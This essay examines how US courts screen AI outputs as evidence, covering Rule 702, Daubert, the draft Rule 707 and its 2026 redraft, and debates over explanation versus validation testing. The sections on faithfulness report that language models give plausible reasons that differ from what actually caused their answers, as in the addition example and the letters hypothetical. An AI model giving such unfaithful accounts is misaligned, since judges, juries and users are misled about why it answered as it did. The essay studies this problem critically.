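# Explaining AI outputs and admitting them as evidence in court

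## What courts ask of expert evidence and what it means to explain an AI output

An AI output is a conclusion, score, comparison or text that an artificial intelligence system produced and that someone offers in court to prove a fact. Examples include a facial recognition system's match between a photograph and a name, and a chatbot's opinion on who wrote a letter. A court needs a reason to trust such an output. The party offering it can try to show how the system reached its answer, or that the system is right often enough to be trusted even if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, contain no rule written for AI outputs, so lawyers and judges mostly reason from the rules for human experts.

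In a hypothetical case, a city official receives two anonymous threatening letters a month apart. The police suspect a builder who lost a city contract and obtain 400 of his emails. A detective pastes the letters and emails into a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, identifies the emails as the suspect's, and asks whether he also wrote the letters. The model's answer is that he wrote both, and it includes two reasons: the letters and emails all misspell "definitely" as "definately", and they all open complaints with "for the record". The prosecutor, who wants the jury to hear this answer, is its proponent. The suspect, against whom the prosecutor offers it, is the opponent.

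### Judge, jury and expert witness

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it, and the jurors decide its weight, meaning how much they believe it. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both. A judge who admits the letters comparison does not endorse it, and the defence can still cross-examine whoever presents it, call a rival expert and urge the jury to ignore it. But if nobody objects, the judge does not have to make a finding on an expert's reliability, according to *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual that the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center publish for federal judges.

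Most witnesses may testify only to what they perceived and to everyday opinions. Someone who has seen blood before can testify that a stain looked like blood, but a witness must qualify as an expert to say that bruising around the eyes points to skull trauma. Both examples come from a Tennessee case, *State v. Brown* (1992), cited in the drafters' notes to the federal rules, which are printed with the rules in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023). The notes adopt that court's distinction between lay opinion, which comes from reasoning familiar in everyday life, and expert opinion, which comes from reasoning that only specialists can master. Experts also need no first-hand knowledge. They may work from material that others give them, including material the jury could not otherwise see, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it.

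The law grants this latitude because jurors sometimes cannot draw an inference for themselves. Any juror can see "definately" in both the letters and the emails, but how strongly the misspelling suggests a single writer depends on how many other people make the same mistake, which jurors have no way of knowing. The judge screens the expert first because jurors who cannot draw the inference may also fail to notice when an expert has drawn it badly.

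### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Judges screen expert testimony under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party offering the testimony must also show the judge that four other requirements are more likely than not met.

| Requirement | In the letters case |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact | Whether jurors need help to judge what the shared habits of writing mean |
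| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Whether two letters and 400 emails hold enough text for a comparison |
| (c) The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods | Whether this model, given this kind of prompt, can tell one author from another |
| (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case | Whether the detective ran the comparison properly, and whether "he wrote both" claims more than the method can support |

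The words "more likely than not" entered the rule on December 1, 2023. The standard was older, but many courts had let experts testify without applying it. When an opponent objected that an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method, those courts treated the objection as a question of how much weight the testimony deserved, and left it to the jury. In their 2023 note in the U.S. Code, the drafters call such rulings an incorrect application of the rules. The judge must first find that each requirement is met, and only then does the jury weigh the remaining criticisms. For example, an expert with a sufficient basis can testify without having read every existing study, and the opponent can raise the unread studies before the jury. In the letters case, if the defense objected that nobody had checked the model's accuracy on short letters, the prosecutor could not answer that the jury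 would take this into account.

However, the proponent has to show only that the method is reliable, and a reliable method can still give a wrong answer in a given case. The prosecutor has to persuade the judge that the method used to identify who wrote the letters was sound, not that the suspect wrote them.

To assess soundness, judges start with five factors the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the technique has been or can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. No single factor decides the matter, and judges may add others. Before *Daubert*, many courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which general acceptance was the only test. Rule 702 and *Daubert* together make up the expert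 reliability test.

Two later decisions matter for AI. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff's experts blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs, relying partly on a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court found too wide an "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion, which were connected only by the experts' say-so. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's screening duty to every kind of expert, including those who work from experience. The witness in that case had blamed a burst tire on a defect, using a four-part test of his own that no other tire expert supported. He had also discounted signs, under the same test, that the tire had been improperly inflated. The appeals court that reconsidered *Daubert* after the Supreme Court's ruling had already complained of receiving only "the experts'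 qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", as the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center recount. A language model's confident paragraph about spelling habits is a similar assurance until somebody checks it.

Still, the drafters observed in 2000 that courts had rarely rejected expert testimony since *Daubert*. In 2023 they were stricter about forensic experts. They said these experts should avoid claiming certainty when a method is subjective, and that the judge should learn the experts' error rates where possible. They singled out feature comparison, which is evidence that two items share a set of features. The comparison of the letters with the emails is evidence of this kind. A reliable method might support a statement that the letters and emails share unusual writing habits that few other writers combine. A flat statement that the suspect wrote both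 letters needs much more support.

### How a language model arrives at its text

Requirement (c) is hard to apply to a language model because its developers do not write down the steps for comparing two authors. Instead, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text, checks its prediction of each next piece of a passage against the real one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later predictions. Further training then enables the model to answer questions. When the detective submits the letters, the software splits the text into words and parts of words and represents each one as numbers. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) introduces these representations to judges as embeddings. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw on the parts of the text most relevant to the next prediction. The model then calculates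 a probability for each possible next piece. The software picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs on the same letters may therefore produce different answers.

Nobody programmed the model with a rule that texts sharing a rare misspelling probably share an author. If training has produced something like that rule, it is spread across a great many parameters, each of which also affects answers about subjects such as cookery or tax. A developer could print out every parameter and repeat every multiplication that led to the suspect's name. Even a complete printout would explain nothing to a jury, because none of its numbers is labelled "spelling" or "tone". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's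 developers". Researchers have since traced some of these strategies in part, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

### Three meanings of "explanation"

A lawyer who demands an explanation of the letters comparison could mean any of three things, and it is easy to pass off an answer to one as an answer to another.

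A general account describes how the system works. The two paragraphs above are a general account of language models, and they would be the same if the output had named someone else. A causal account explains why the system produced a particular output. Here, it would identify which features of the letters, emails and prompt led the model to name the builder. A justification gives reasons to believe the conclusion. For example, very few people might combine the two writing habits, or the model might rarely have been wrong about similar letters whose authors were known.

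The justification a model gives for an output differs from the actual cause more often than one might expect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from earlier research in which a model added 36 and 59. Researchers found features that worked like a lookup table, covering sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60, alongside features that did ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method justifies the answer of 95, but as a causal account it leaves out the lookup features.

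The letters case could go wrong in the same way, with more at stake. The shared misspelling might be good evidence against the builder, even though the model named him mainly because the detective's prompt had identified him as the suspect. The justification would still hold, but the model's answer would add nothing to it, because the model would only be repeating the detective's suspicion.

The three meanings also appear separately in current rule-making. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has held back a proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence offered without an expert for further study. The rule's draft note discusses, at different points, information about how and why a process works, systems that reach a particular result in a way nobody can explain, and validation studies, which measure how often a system errs.

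### Faithfulness and intervention

Researchers call an explanation of an AI output faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and plausible if it merely sounds right. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would make a difference (causal relevance). The answer must depend on those steps, not on something else that the steps conceal (causal dependence). The explanation must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and its reasoning must be good (soundness). They accept a simplified account, without a record of each internal calculation, if it gets the important causes and the relations between them right.

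They call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second view suits a courtroom better. If the model named the builder because of a bad argument, a faithful explanation has to include that argument, and the defence would want to see it. The quality of the argument should be assessed under justification.

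Researchers can test a causal account of an output by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes. They can make that change inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes one of their experiments. Given the words "the opposite of small is", the model would normally continue with "large". The researchers found the internal values that represented the idea of an antonym and replaced them with the values for a synonym. The model then produced "little", which supports the claim that the original values helped cause the original answer.

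The thing changed can also be part of the input, which takes no access to the model's insides. In the letters case an examiner could correct "definately" wherever it occurs in the letters, leave every other character alone, and submit the material again. Since chance enters into each run, one repetition proves little, and the examiner should compare rates over many:

effect of the misspelling = (share of runs naming the suspect with the misspelling) − (share of runs naming him without it)

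Suppose the model names the builder in 90 out of 100 runs with the original letters and in 88 with the corrected ones. The misspelling, which the model gave as a reason, then made almost no difference. Suppose also that the count falls to 35 when the prompt omits the detective's remark about whose emails they are. That remark was a major cause, but the model did not give it as a reason. Even if the explanation sounds sensible, it fails on relevance and completeness.

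A change that makes no difference can mislead, though, because either of the two shared habits might have been enough by itself. If so, correcting the misspelling or deleting "for the record" would not alter the answer, because the other habit would remain. The examiner has to change both at once to find out that they produced the answer. The number of combinations worth testing depends on how many causes the explanation names and how many others the defence can think of.

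## Finding the US rule that governs an AI output

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. A language model is not a witness, so whether the letters comparison must meet the expert reliability test depends first on how the prosecutor brings it into the case. The prosecutor can do this in four ways, and only the first clearly requires the comparison to meet the test.

| Route | Who speaks for the output | What the prosecutor must show |
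|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 | An expert who relied on the model in forming an opinion | All four reliability requirements, each more likely than not |
| Rule 701 | A lay witness, such as the detective who ran the program | That the testimony rests on what the witness perceived, helps the jury and does not draw on specialized knowledge |
| Rule 902(13) | Nobody in person; a qualified person signs a certificate | That the record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results |
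| Rule 901(b)(9) | Anyone who can describe the process | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the process produces an accurate result |

### How an opinion can get in without an expert

If a forensic linguist uses the model and gives her own opinion on who wrote the letters, the judge examines her reliance on it under Rule 702, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules confirms in its May 2026 report. She has to show that the model can tell authors apart and that she used it properly. A linguist who can only repeat the model's answer should fail, much as the experts in *Joiner* did. If the judge admits the linguist's opinion, the defence can at least cross-examine her.

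The prosecutor might prefer to call the detective, who would testify that he gave the program the letters and the emails and that it identified the builder as the author of both letters. The defence would object that Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that draw on specialized knowledge. The drafters added that limit in 2000 to stop parties from getting around Rule 702 by presenting an expert's opinion through a lay witness. The prosecutor could reply that the detective is giving no opinion about authorship, only reporting words he saw on a screen, and that any opinion in those words is the model's.

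A judge can reject that reply, hold that the prosecutor is offering expert opinion, and exclude it, but nothing in the current text clearly requires the judge to do so. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the problem with the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, told its members in May 2026 that a judge could admit a program's analytical conclusions through a lay witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny. Her example was Cellebrite, software that investigators use to copy the contents of phones. It can also analyse those contents, for instance to identify a suspect's key contacts. The committee's own example is facial recognition, reported by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

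The rule against hearsay would normally block second-hand opinions like this. If the detective tried to repeat what a linguist had told him over the phone, the judge would ordinarily stop him, because the defence could not cross-examine her in front of the jury. The committee thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI outputs, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine a program. Oddly, the model's opinion may therefore face fewer obstacles than an opinion the linguist gave by phone.

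Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace even the detective's testimony. The rule, in force since 2017, spares parties the cost of bringing in a technician to testify that a computer log is genuine. In the letters case, a police computer specialist might certify that the printout is a true record of what the model produced on a given date. The certificate could be accurate even if the builder had never seen the letters. The drafters of the rule wrote in their note that the opponent can still object that the certified information is unreliable. But the opponent has to find a rule that sets a standard of reliability, and if Rule 702 does not apply, no other rule is an obvious candidate.

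Rule 901(b)(9) governs authenticity, meaning that an item is what its proponent says it is, although the rule refers to an accurate result. The standard for authenticity is low. Suppose the software's salesman testifies that it picked the right author in nine out of ten demonstrations. A reasonable jury could believe him and conclude that the software is accurate, so the judge can treat the printout as authentic without believing him. Under Rule 702, the judge would have to be persuaded, and would want to know how long the demonstration texts were and who chose them. The meaning of "accurate" is also unclear for a chatbot. The system may be accurate in the sense that it records and prints exactly what the model generates, and still be poor at naming authors.

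Authentication is only one condition of admissibility, so the defence could also invoke Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude evidence that is likely to mislead the jury. But the defence would have to show that this danger substantially outweighs the value of the evidence, whereas under Rule 702 the burden is on the prosecutor.

### Rule 707 as published

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules first considered adding a subdivision on machines to Rule 702. It decided against this because the rule had just changed in 2023, and because a subdivision on one kind of evidence would fit poorly in a rule that covers every expert. In May 2025 it recommended publishing a separate Rule 707 instead. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (usually called the Standing Committee), which supervises the advisory committees, published the draft that August in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal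 Rules* (2025), with comments due by February 16, 2026.

The published text covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The detective could still have testified under this draft, but the prosecutor would first have had to satisfy the judge that the model's method was reliable and that the detective had applied it reliably.

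By the deadline, 59 written comments had arrived. According to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, three supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it subject to revisions and 27 opposed it, which leaves two unclassified. A bare majority therefore supported some form of the rule, but few supported it as drafted. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers at the first of two public hearings as sceptical.

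Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it covers faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents. The exemption for simple instruments did little to help, since nobody could say which instruments were simple. A thermometer surely is, but a breath-alcohol analyser might not be. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the committee as its Reporter, largely agreed and proposed replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and deleting the exemption.

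Another complaint was that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates and comments on business regulation, applauded the aim in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) but argued that the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule on how to admit AI outputs without an expert can be read as permission to do without one. Some commenters wanted to prevent this by requiring an expert every time. Others replied that good validation tests could show an AI system to be reliable, and that a strict requirement might seem outdated once systems improved.

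Capra leaned towards the second group, but he gave the committee three versions to choose from. The first required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. The second ordinarily required one but allowed exceptions. The third also required an expert at trial, so that the jury could always watch a witness being cross-examined. The third would have closed the gap completely, but it would also have made Rule 707 pointless, because Rule 702 already governs if an expert must always testify.

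In written testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January 15 hearing, some critics objected to borrowing from Rule 702 because readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms suited to models and algorithms. They urged the committee to write standards for machines directly. Capra replied that experts often rely on AI when they testify, so separate standards would require a judge to apply one test to a linguist and another to the model she had used. That is a practical concern, but it does not address the complaint that "reliable principles and methods" is an awkward phrase for a system whose method nobody wrote down.

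### Whether the problem exists yet

A dispute over timing slowed the rule most. The Department of Justice told the committee in May 2026 that the anticipated problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet appeared in court. It would prefer to have no Rule 707. In its view, judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

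The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association had written that such evidence was already appearing in court, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee the same. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships. She argued that only the AI tool does work that an expert would normally do.

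Neither side produced a count. Reported decisions would be a poor guide anyway, because a judge rules on an expert-like output only if somebody objects. A defence lawyer who mistakes the detective's printout for a routine computer record will not object, so there will be no ruling to find. The Department is right that Rule 611 lets a judge demand an expert, but that protects the builder less than a duty to find the output reliable, because the judge can choose not to use the power.

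### The redraft of May 2026

At its meeting of May 7, 2026, the committee preferred Capra's second version. It has five clauses.

Clause (a) applies when evidence is a product of artificial intelligence, comes without an expert witness, and would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The proponent must then establish the four requirements, which the redraft sets out in full, whereas the 2025 text only cross-referred to Rule 702. The clause omits the words "more likely than not", which is strange so soon after the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. The accompanying note includes that standard, and a separate amendment to Rule 104(a) would state it for admissibility questions generally. The committee approved that amendment for publication at the same meeting.

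Clause (b) contains the main compromise. A proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof that the output meets requirements (2) to (4), such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. In the letters case, the prosecutor would need either someone who understands the model or unusually good test results on texts like these, which are unlikely to exist for a general-purpose chatbot.

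Roth took the word "provide" to mean that the expert need not testify in person, since parties already submit experts' conclusions by affidavit in hearings on expert evidence. The drafters also accept in their note that a proponent could use an expert to persuade the judge to admit the output, then present it to the jury without one. The jury would hear the detective and see the printout, but would not hear from the only person able to explain the model. The drafters concede that the inability to cross-examine is a concern, and suggest a limiting instruction, which is a warning from the judge about how to treat the evidence.

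Clause (c) makes reasonable notice a condition of admissibility, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond. The 2025 draft mentioned notice only in its explanatory note. The new clause doesn't specify a number of days. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not learn until the trial has started that he needs his own expert. As written, the clause would require notice from the builder as well as the prosecutor if the builder wanted to use an AI output to answer the letters comparison.

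Clause (d) exempts facts that a court may judicially notice, meaning facts so well established that no party has to prove them. Capra gave the example of distances from Google Maps, which courts already judicially notice. The Department of Justice called judicial notice too subjective to be a dependable exemption for accepted technology. Roth expected courts to settle on a list after a transition period.

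Clause (e) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The wording comes from a 2020 federal statute. It may not fix the overbreadth that commenters complained about. The definition does not require a system to learn from data, so, read literally, it covers much ordinary software that makes predictions. The Department, which uses a different definition, worried about the many courtroom technologies that mix AI with other techniques. Lawyers could also dispute whether the definition covers an opinion about who wrote a letter last year, since that may not be a prediction.

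The drafters' note to the redraft lists what a judge would usually consider. For the letters, the judge would ask whether the model's training data suit writers like the builder, whether anyone has validated the model on similar material, and whether the detective's session left records that would let someone reproduce the answer. The judge would also ask whether independent evaluators and the defence had access to the system, and whether the defence had received as much information about the answer as it would get about a human expert's conclusion.

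The drafters say in the note that they do not mean to encourage parties to choose AI over live experts, and they expect that a proponent will ordinarily be unable to meet the standards without a live expert. This answers the Washington Legal Foundation's complaint better than the 2025 text did. How well it works in practice would depend on how often judges found circumstances "exceptional", a word the redraft does not define.

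### From the May decision to the end of 2026

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agreed that changes on this scale would require a second round of public comment, but decided not to start one. It voted unanimously to study the redraft further in the fall, with technologists and practising lawyers present. In its report for the Standing Committee's June 3 and 4 meeting, it did not recommend action on Rule 707 "at this time". By then, Bloomberg Law had calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect.

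That estimate fits the ordinary timetable. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, told members in May that a companion rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 1, 2028. Waiting a year moves the earliest date to December 2029.

The companion rule, a draft Rule 901(c), concerns fabricated recordings, images and documents, which raise the separate question of authenticity. The opponent of a fake video denies that it is genuine, but the builder can accept that the model produced its answer and still deny that the answer is right. In a Federal Judicial Center survey in early 2026, 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had met a challenge to the authenticity of allegedly fabricated evidence.

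Both drafts went to a symposium at the committee's meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group of corporations and defence lawyers, wrote beforehand in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the question for the day was whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to word it so that courts and companies could work with it. The committee had planned one panel of AI experts, partly to settle the definitions, and one of civil and criminal litigators who could describe what they were seeing in court.

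Fabricated media drew most of the attention. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on the subject, where a policy counsel from OpenAI said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) led with the same warning. The warning is serious for Rule 901(c), but it does not affect whether the detective's printout needs an expert to support it.

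Rule 707 was still a draft at the end of the year, with no force in any court. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. The builder's lawyer therefore has to work with the existing rules. The lawyer can object under Rule 701 that the detective is giving an expert's opinion, ask the judge to apply Rule 702 to the substance of that opinion, and ask for an expert under Rule 611 if the judge declines.

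State courts have their own rules of evidence, though many follow the federal ones closely, and a state could act before the federal government does. *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), a note by the large litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, mentions parallel state initiatives. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence listed proposed federal Rule 707 as new business on its *Agenda* (2025) for December 5, 2025, and set its next meeting for a year later.

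## Deciding whether an explanation is required and what it must show

Suppose the builder's lawyer persuades the judge to apply Rule 702 to the letters comparison. The prosecutor must then show that reliable principles and methods produced it, but the rule does not specify whether anyone must explain how the model reached its answer. Some legal writers think a judge must be able to follow a method from the evidence to the conclusion before calling it reliable. If they are right, almost nothing a large language model produces can meet the expert reliability test. Others think a good enough record on cases with known answers can replace an explanation. The prosecutor would then need test results.

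### The argument for requiring an explanation

Law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito have made the fullest case for requiring an explanation. Jurs and DeVito (2024), in *Machines Like Me*, argued that a court should admit AI evidence only if the system's method is transparent enough for the judge to assess. DeVito and Jurs (2025), in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*, applied this test to particular technologies. Gas chromatography, a standard laboratory test for identifying drugs, passes because the operator can describe every step and another laboratory can repeat it. Software that separates the DNA of several people in one sample passes only if its maker discloses the source code and the code survives inspection. ChatGPT and similar neural networks fail whatever their makers disclose, because nobody can work out from the code and parameters what method the training has produced.

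On this view the letters comparison is inadmissible, and the prosecutor could not save it by handing over the whole model.

DeVito and Jurs see no reason to treat a computer better than a human expert who cannot describe the steps behind an opinion or name the factors that mattered most, and who says only that he was trained for the work and has never been found wrong. Any judge, they say, would exclude that expert. *Daubert* told judges to look at methods, not conclusions, and they argue that a success rate measures conclusions. They add that it bears on only one of the *Daubert* factors.

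The comparison is unfair to a properly tested system, because the imaginary expert offers only his own word, while a published test gives the opponent something to examine and repeat. Besides measuring the error rate, such a test shows that the technique can be tested, gives reviewers a study to criticise, and may lead scientists to accept the technique. The Supreme Court also said in *Joiner* that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct.

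DeVito and Jurs's better argument is that a good record may not hold in new circumstances. From 1891 a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the right answer about 90% of the time. Scientists later found that he was watching his questioners' body language for the moment to stop. His record was real, but he would have failed with a questioner he could not see. DeVito and Jurs also cite a neural network that told huskies from wolves by whether the photograph contained snow, but they mix up the two animals. In the original experiment, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, the wolves were in the snow, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the photographs to produce a flawed classifier.

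The scientists found the flaw with Hans by testing him under controlled conditions, without explaining what went on in the horse's head. Testing the neural network on photographs of huskies in snow would have exposed its flaw in the same way. Both examples therefore show the danger of narrow tests at least as clearly as the need for an explanation. But somebody has to suspect that the network responds to snow before collecting those photographs, and a person who knows what a system responds to knows what to test.

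The letters case has a problem like the one with the snow. The detective told the model whose emails he was submitting, and that remark may have pushed it towards the builder. Suppose a laboratory had tested the model on 1,000 pairs of texts, without hinting at the answer, and it had judged 95% of them correctly. If the detective's remark did influence the model, that 95% accuracy would be little guide to the reliability of his result. Readers of the study would notice the difference only if they asked whether the prompt could affect the answer.

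Criminal cases also raise a concern about fairness. *Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases* argues that when an opaque system errs, nobody can specify how it went wrong, so the defendant has no meaningful way to challenge the mistake. This goes too far, because the defence could rerun the comparison without the detective's remark and show the jury that the answer changes. But the defence would need access to the same model and the original prompt, and it may have neither.

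### The argument for accepting tests instead

A New York bill on AI evidence, A08110, starts from the opposite position. A supporting memo, quoted in Law360's *NY Bill Proposes New Admissibility Rules For AI Evidence*, concedes that even the programmers cannot precisely understand how such a system reaches its conclusions, but says that "through rigorous testing, we can verify whether those conclusions are accurate and reliable." A judge could then rule on the letters comparison using studies of similar comparisons, without determining what happened inside the model.

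One practical reason not to require a complete causal account of every generative AI tool is that courts would exclude accurate tools along with inaccurate ones. In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, Feigenson and Carney (2025) expect experts to use generative AI to synchronise dozens of recordings of an incident, sharpen blurred images and even create camera angles that no camera recorded. They think the experts' main motive will be to present the facts more clearly and accurately.

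Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* gives a more principled reason for relying on tests. Cross-examination suits a human witness, who can add context and may be lying. A programmer on the witness stand can explain only in general terms how a program produced its output. But the same program is used across cases, so people can test it under many conditions before any trial. Roth wants courts to make independent stress testing a condition of admission. She still values explanation, and worries that its absence harms public trust as well as accuracy.

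Even full access to a program may settle little, as one of Roth's examples shows. A software expert examined the program that runs the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol tester, and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. The reviewing court still admitted the readings, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any error had caused a false reading in the case at hand. It ordered changes to the program for future use. By inspecting the program, the expert found faults that nobody would otherwise have corrected, but the court also needed to know how much they changed the results.

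The history of forensic science supports testing too. DeVito and Jurs warn that AI could repeat the disaster of hair comparison, which courts admitted for decades. Hair examiners could explain their conclusions by putting two hairs under a microscope and pointing to the features they thought alike. But in 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that the method lacked research showing it worked, a gap that experts' clear explanations had helped to hide.

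Testing can replace explanation only if outsiders can see the tests. DeVito and Jurs quote a 2021 review of DNA mixture software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, which found too little public data to assess the software's reliability independently. A judge who accepts a developer's own studies without the data is still relying on the developer's assurances.

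Garrett and Rudin (2024) deny that courts face this choice. They call the superior performance of black-box systems a myth and recommend "glass box" systems, which people can inspect. Roth thinks deep neural networks, the large layered models behind modern AI, cannot become fully explainable without losing the complexity that is supposed to make them useful. Garrett and Rudin's claim is easier to accept for a score calculated from a dozen facts about a person than for a comparison of free-form writing, where nobody has a short list of the features that matter. Even so, a prosecutor who chooses an opaque chatbot should have to explain why a simpler method would not do.

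### Whether human experts can explain themselves

Defenders of AI evidence often reply that human experts cannot trace their own judgments either. A forensic linguist who says that two letters "feel" like the work of one person cannot report what her neurons did. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, makes the comparison for business and other decisions and describes human decision-making as in some ways largely unknowable. It concludes that for most uses of generative AI, people can already get about as much explanation as they expect from a human. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) makes the narrower point that an explanation of an AI system need not follow the flow of bits, just as a person's explanation need not follow signals through neurons.

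The reply works against anyone who demands a record of every calculation, but courts do require explanations from human experts. According to the drafters' 2000 note to Rule 702, a witness who relies mainly on experience, as the linguist does, must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how she applied it reliably to the facts. The judge can reject her explanation.

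Her account may still be wrong about what caused her opinion. She may have suspected the builder from the start and found the spelling evidence afterwards. But the defence can hold her to the reasons she gives. If she testifies that "definately" is strong evidence of a single author, they can show her a letter in which somebody else made the same mistake and ask why she does not attribute that letter to the builder too. A chatbot can give different reasons the next time it is run, and nobody has sworn to any of them.

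The comparison with human experts also supports AI evidence less than its defenders suppose. Courts believed hair examiners and bite-mark experts partly because they judged these experts by the ordinary standards for human witnesses. If those standards let in unproven methods, courts should test human experts, such as linguists, as well as AI models.

### The compromise in the Rule 707 note

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules takes a position between the two views in its draft note to Rule 707. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a process reaches its result, the process should usually fail the reliability requirements, but validation studies may be enough to satisfy them. DeVito and Jurs's approach would not let any study do this for a neural network, while the New York memo's approach has no presumption against unexplainable processes for a study to overcome.

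For the letters, the presumption would rightly put the burden on the prosecutor, who chose the chatbot. The prosecutor would need studies of a task close to what the detective did, with a similar prompt, that reported failures as well as successes. A high general score on examinations or coding tasks would not be enough.

The note gives judges a lot of discretion, because much depends on when they call a process inexplicable. One judge might call every language model inexplicable, while another might be satisfied by an expert's general account of language models. A judge could also use the draft's reasoning when applying Rule 702 today, though this would be safer with some idea of what an explanation has to achieve.

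### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Computer scientists worked on that problem long before chatbots, when they built expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written with the help of human specialists. People sometimes cite fidelity, understandability and sufficiency as the requirements for a good explanation. William Swartout and Johanna Moore set out all three in a 1993 chapter on expert systems. They also wrote that the part of the system that produces explanations should not take too much work to build or slow the system down too much.

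Fidelity is an older requirement that an explanation reflect the system's actual knowledge and reasoning. Researchers now call such an explanation faithful. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, credit the requirement to papers that Swartout published in 1983 and 1990. To ensure fidelity, Moore and Paris insisted that a program generate its explanations from the same stored knowledge it used to solve the problem. They ruled out text that a programmer had written in advance, because someone might change the program without updating the text.

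Their example was a program that advised programmers on their code. It recommended replacing one command with another because the replacement could assign values to more kinds of variable. The program's knowledge base recorded this difference, and the program used it to explain the recommendation. A language model has no comparable knowledge base, written by its developers, to consult. When the detective asks the model for its reasons, it generates them in the same way as any other text, so their wording alone cannot establish that they reflect how the model produced its output.

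An explanation is understandable if the people receiving it can follow it. Understandability often conflicts with fidelity, since a complete printout of the model's calculations is faithful but useless to a juror. The paragraph about "definately" is easy to follow but may be wrong about the cause. An expert has to simplify the explanation without omitting the important causes.

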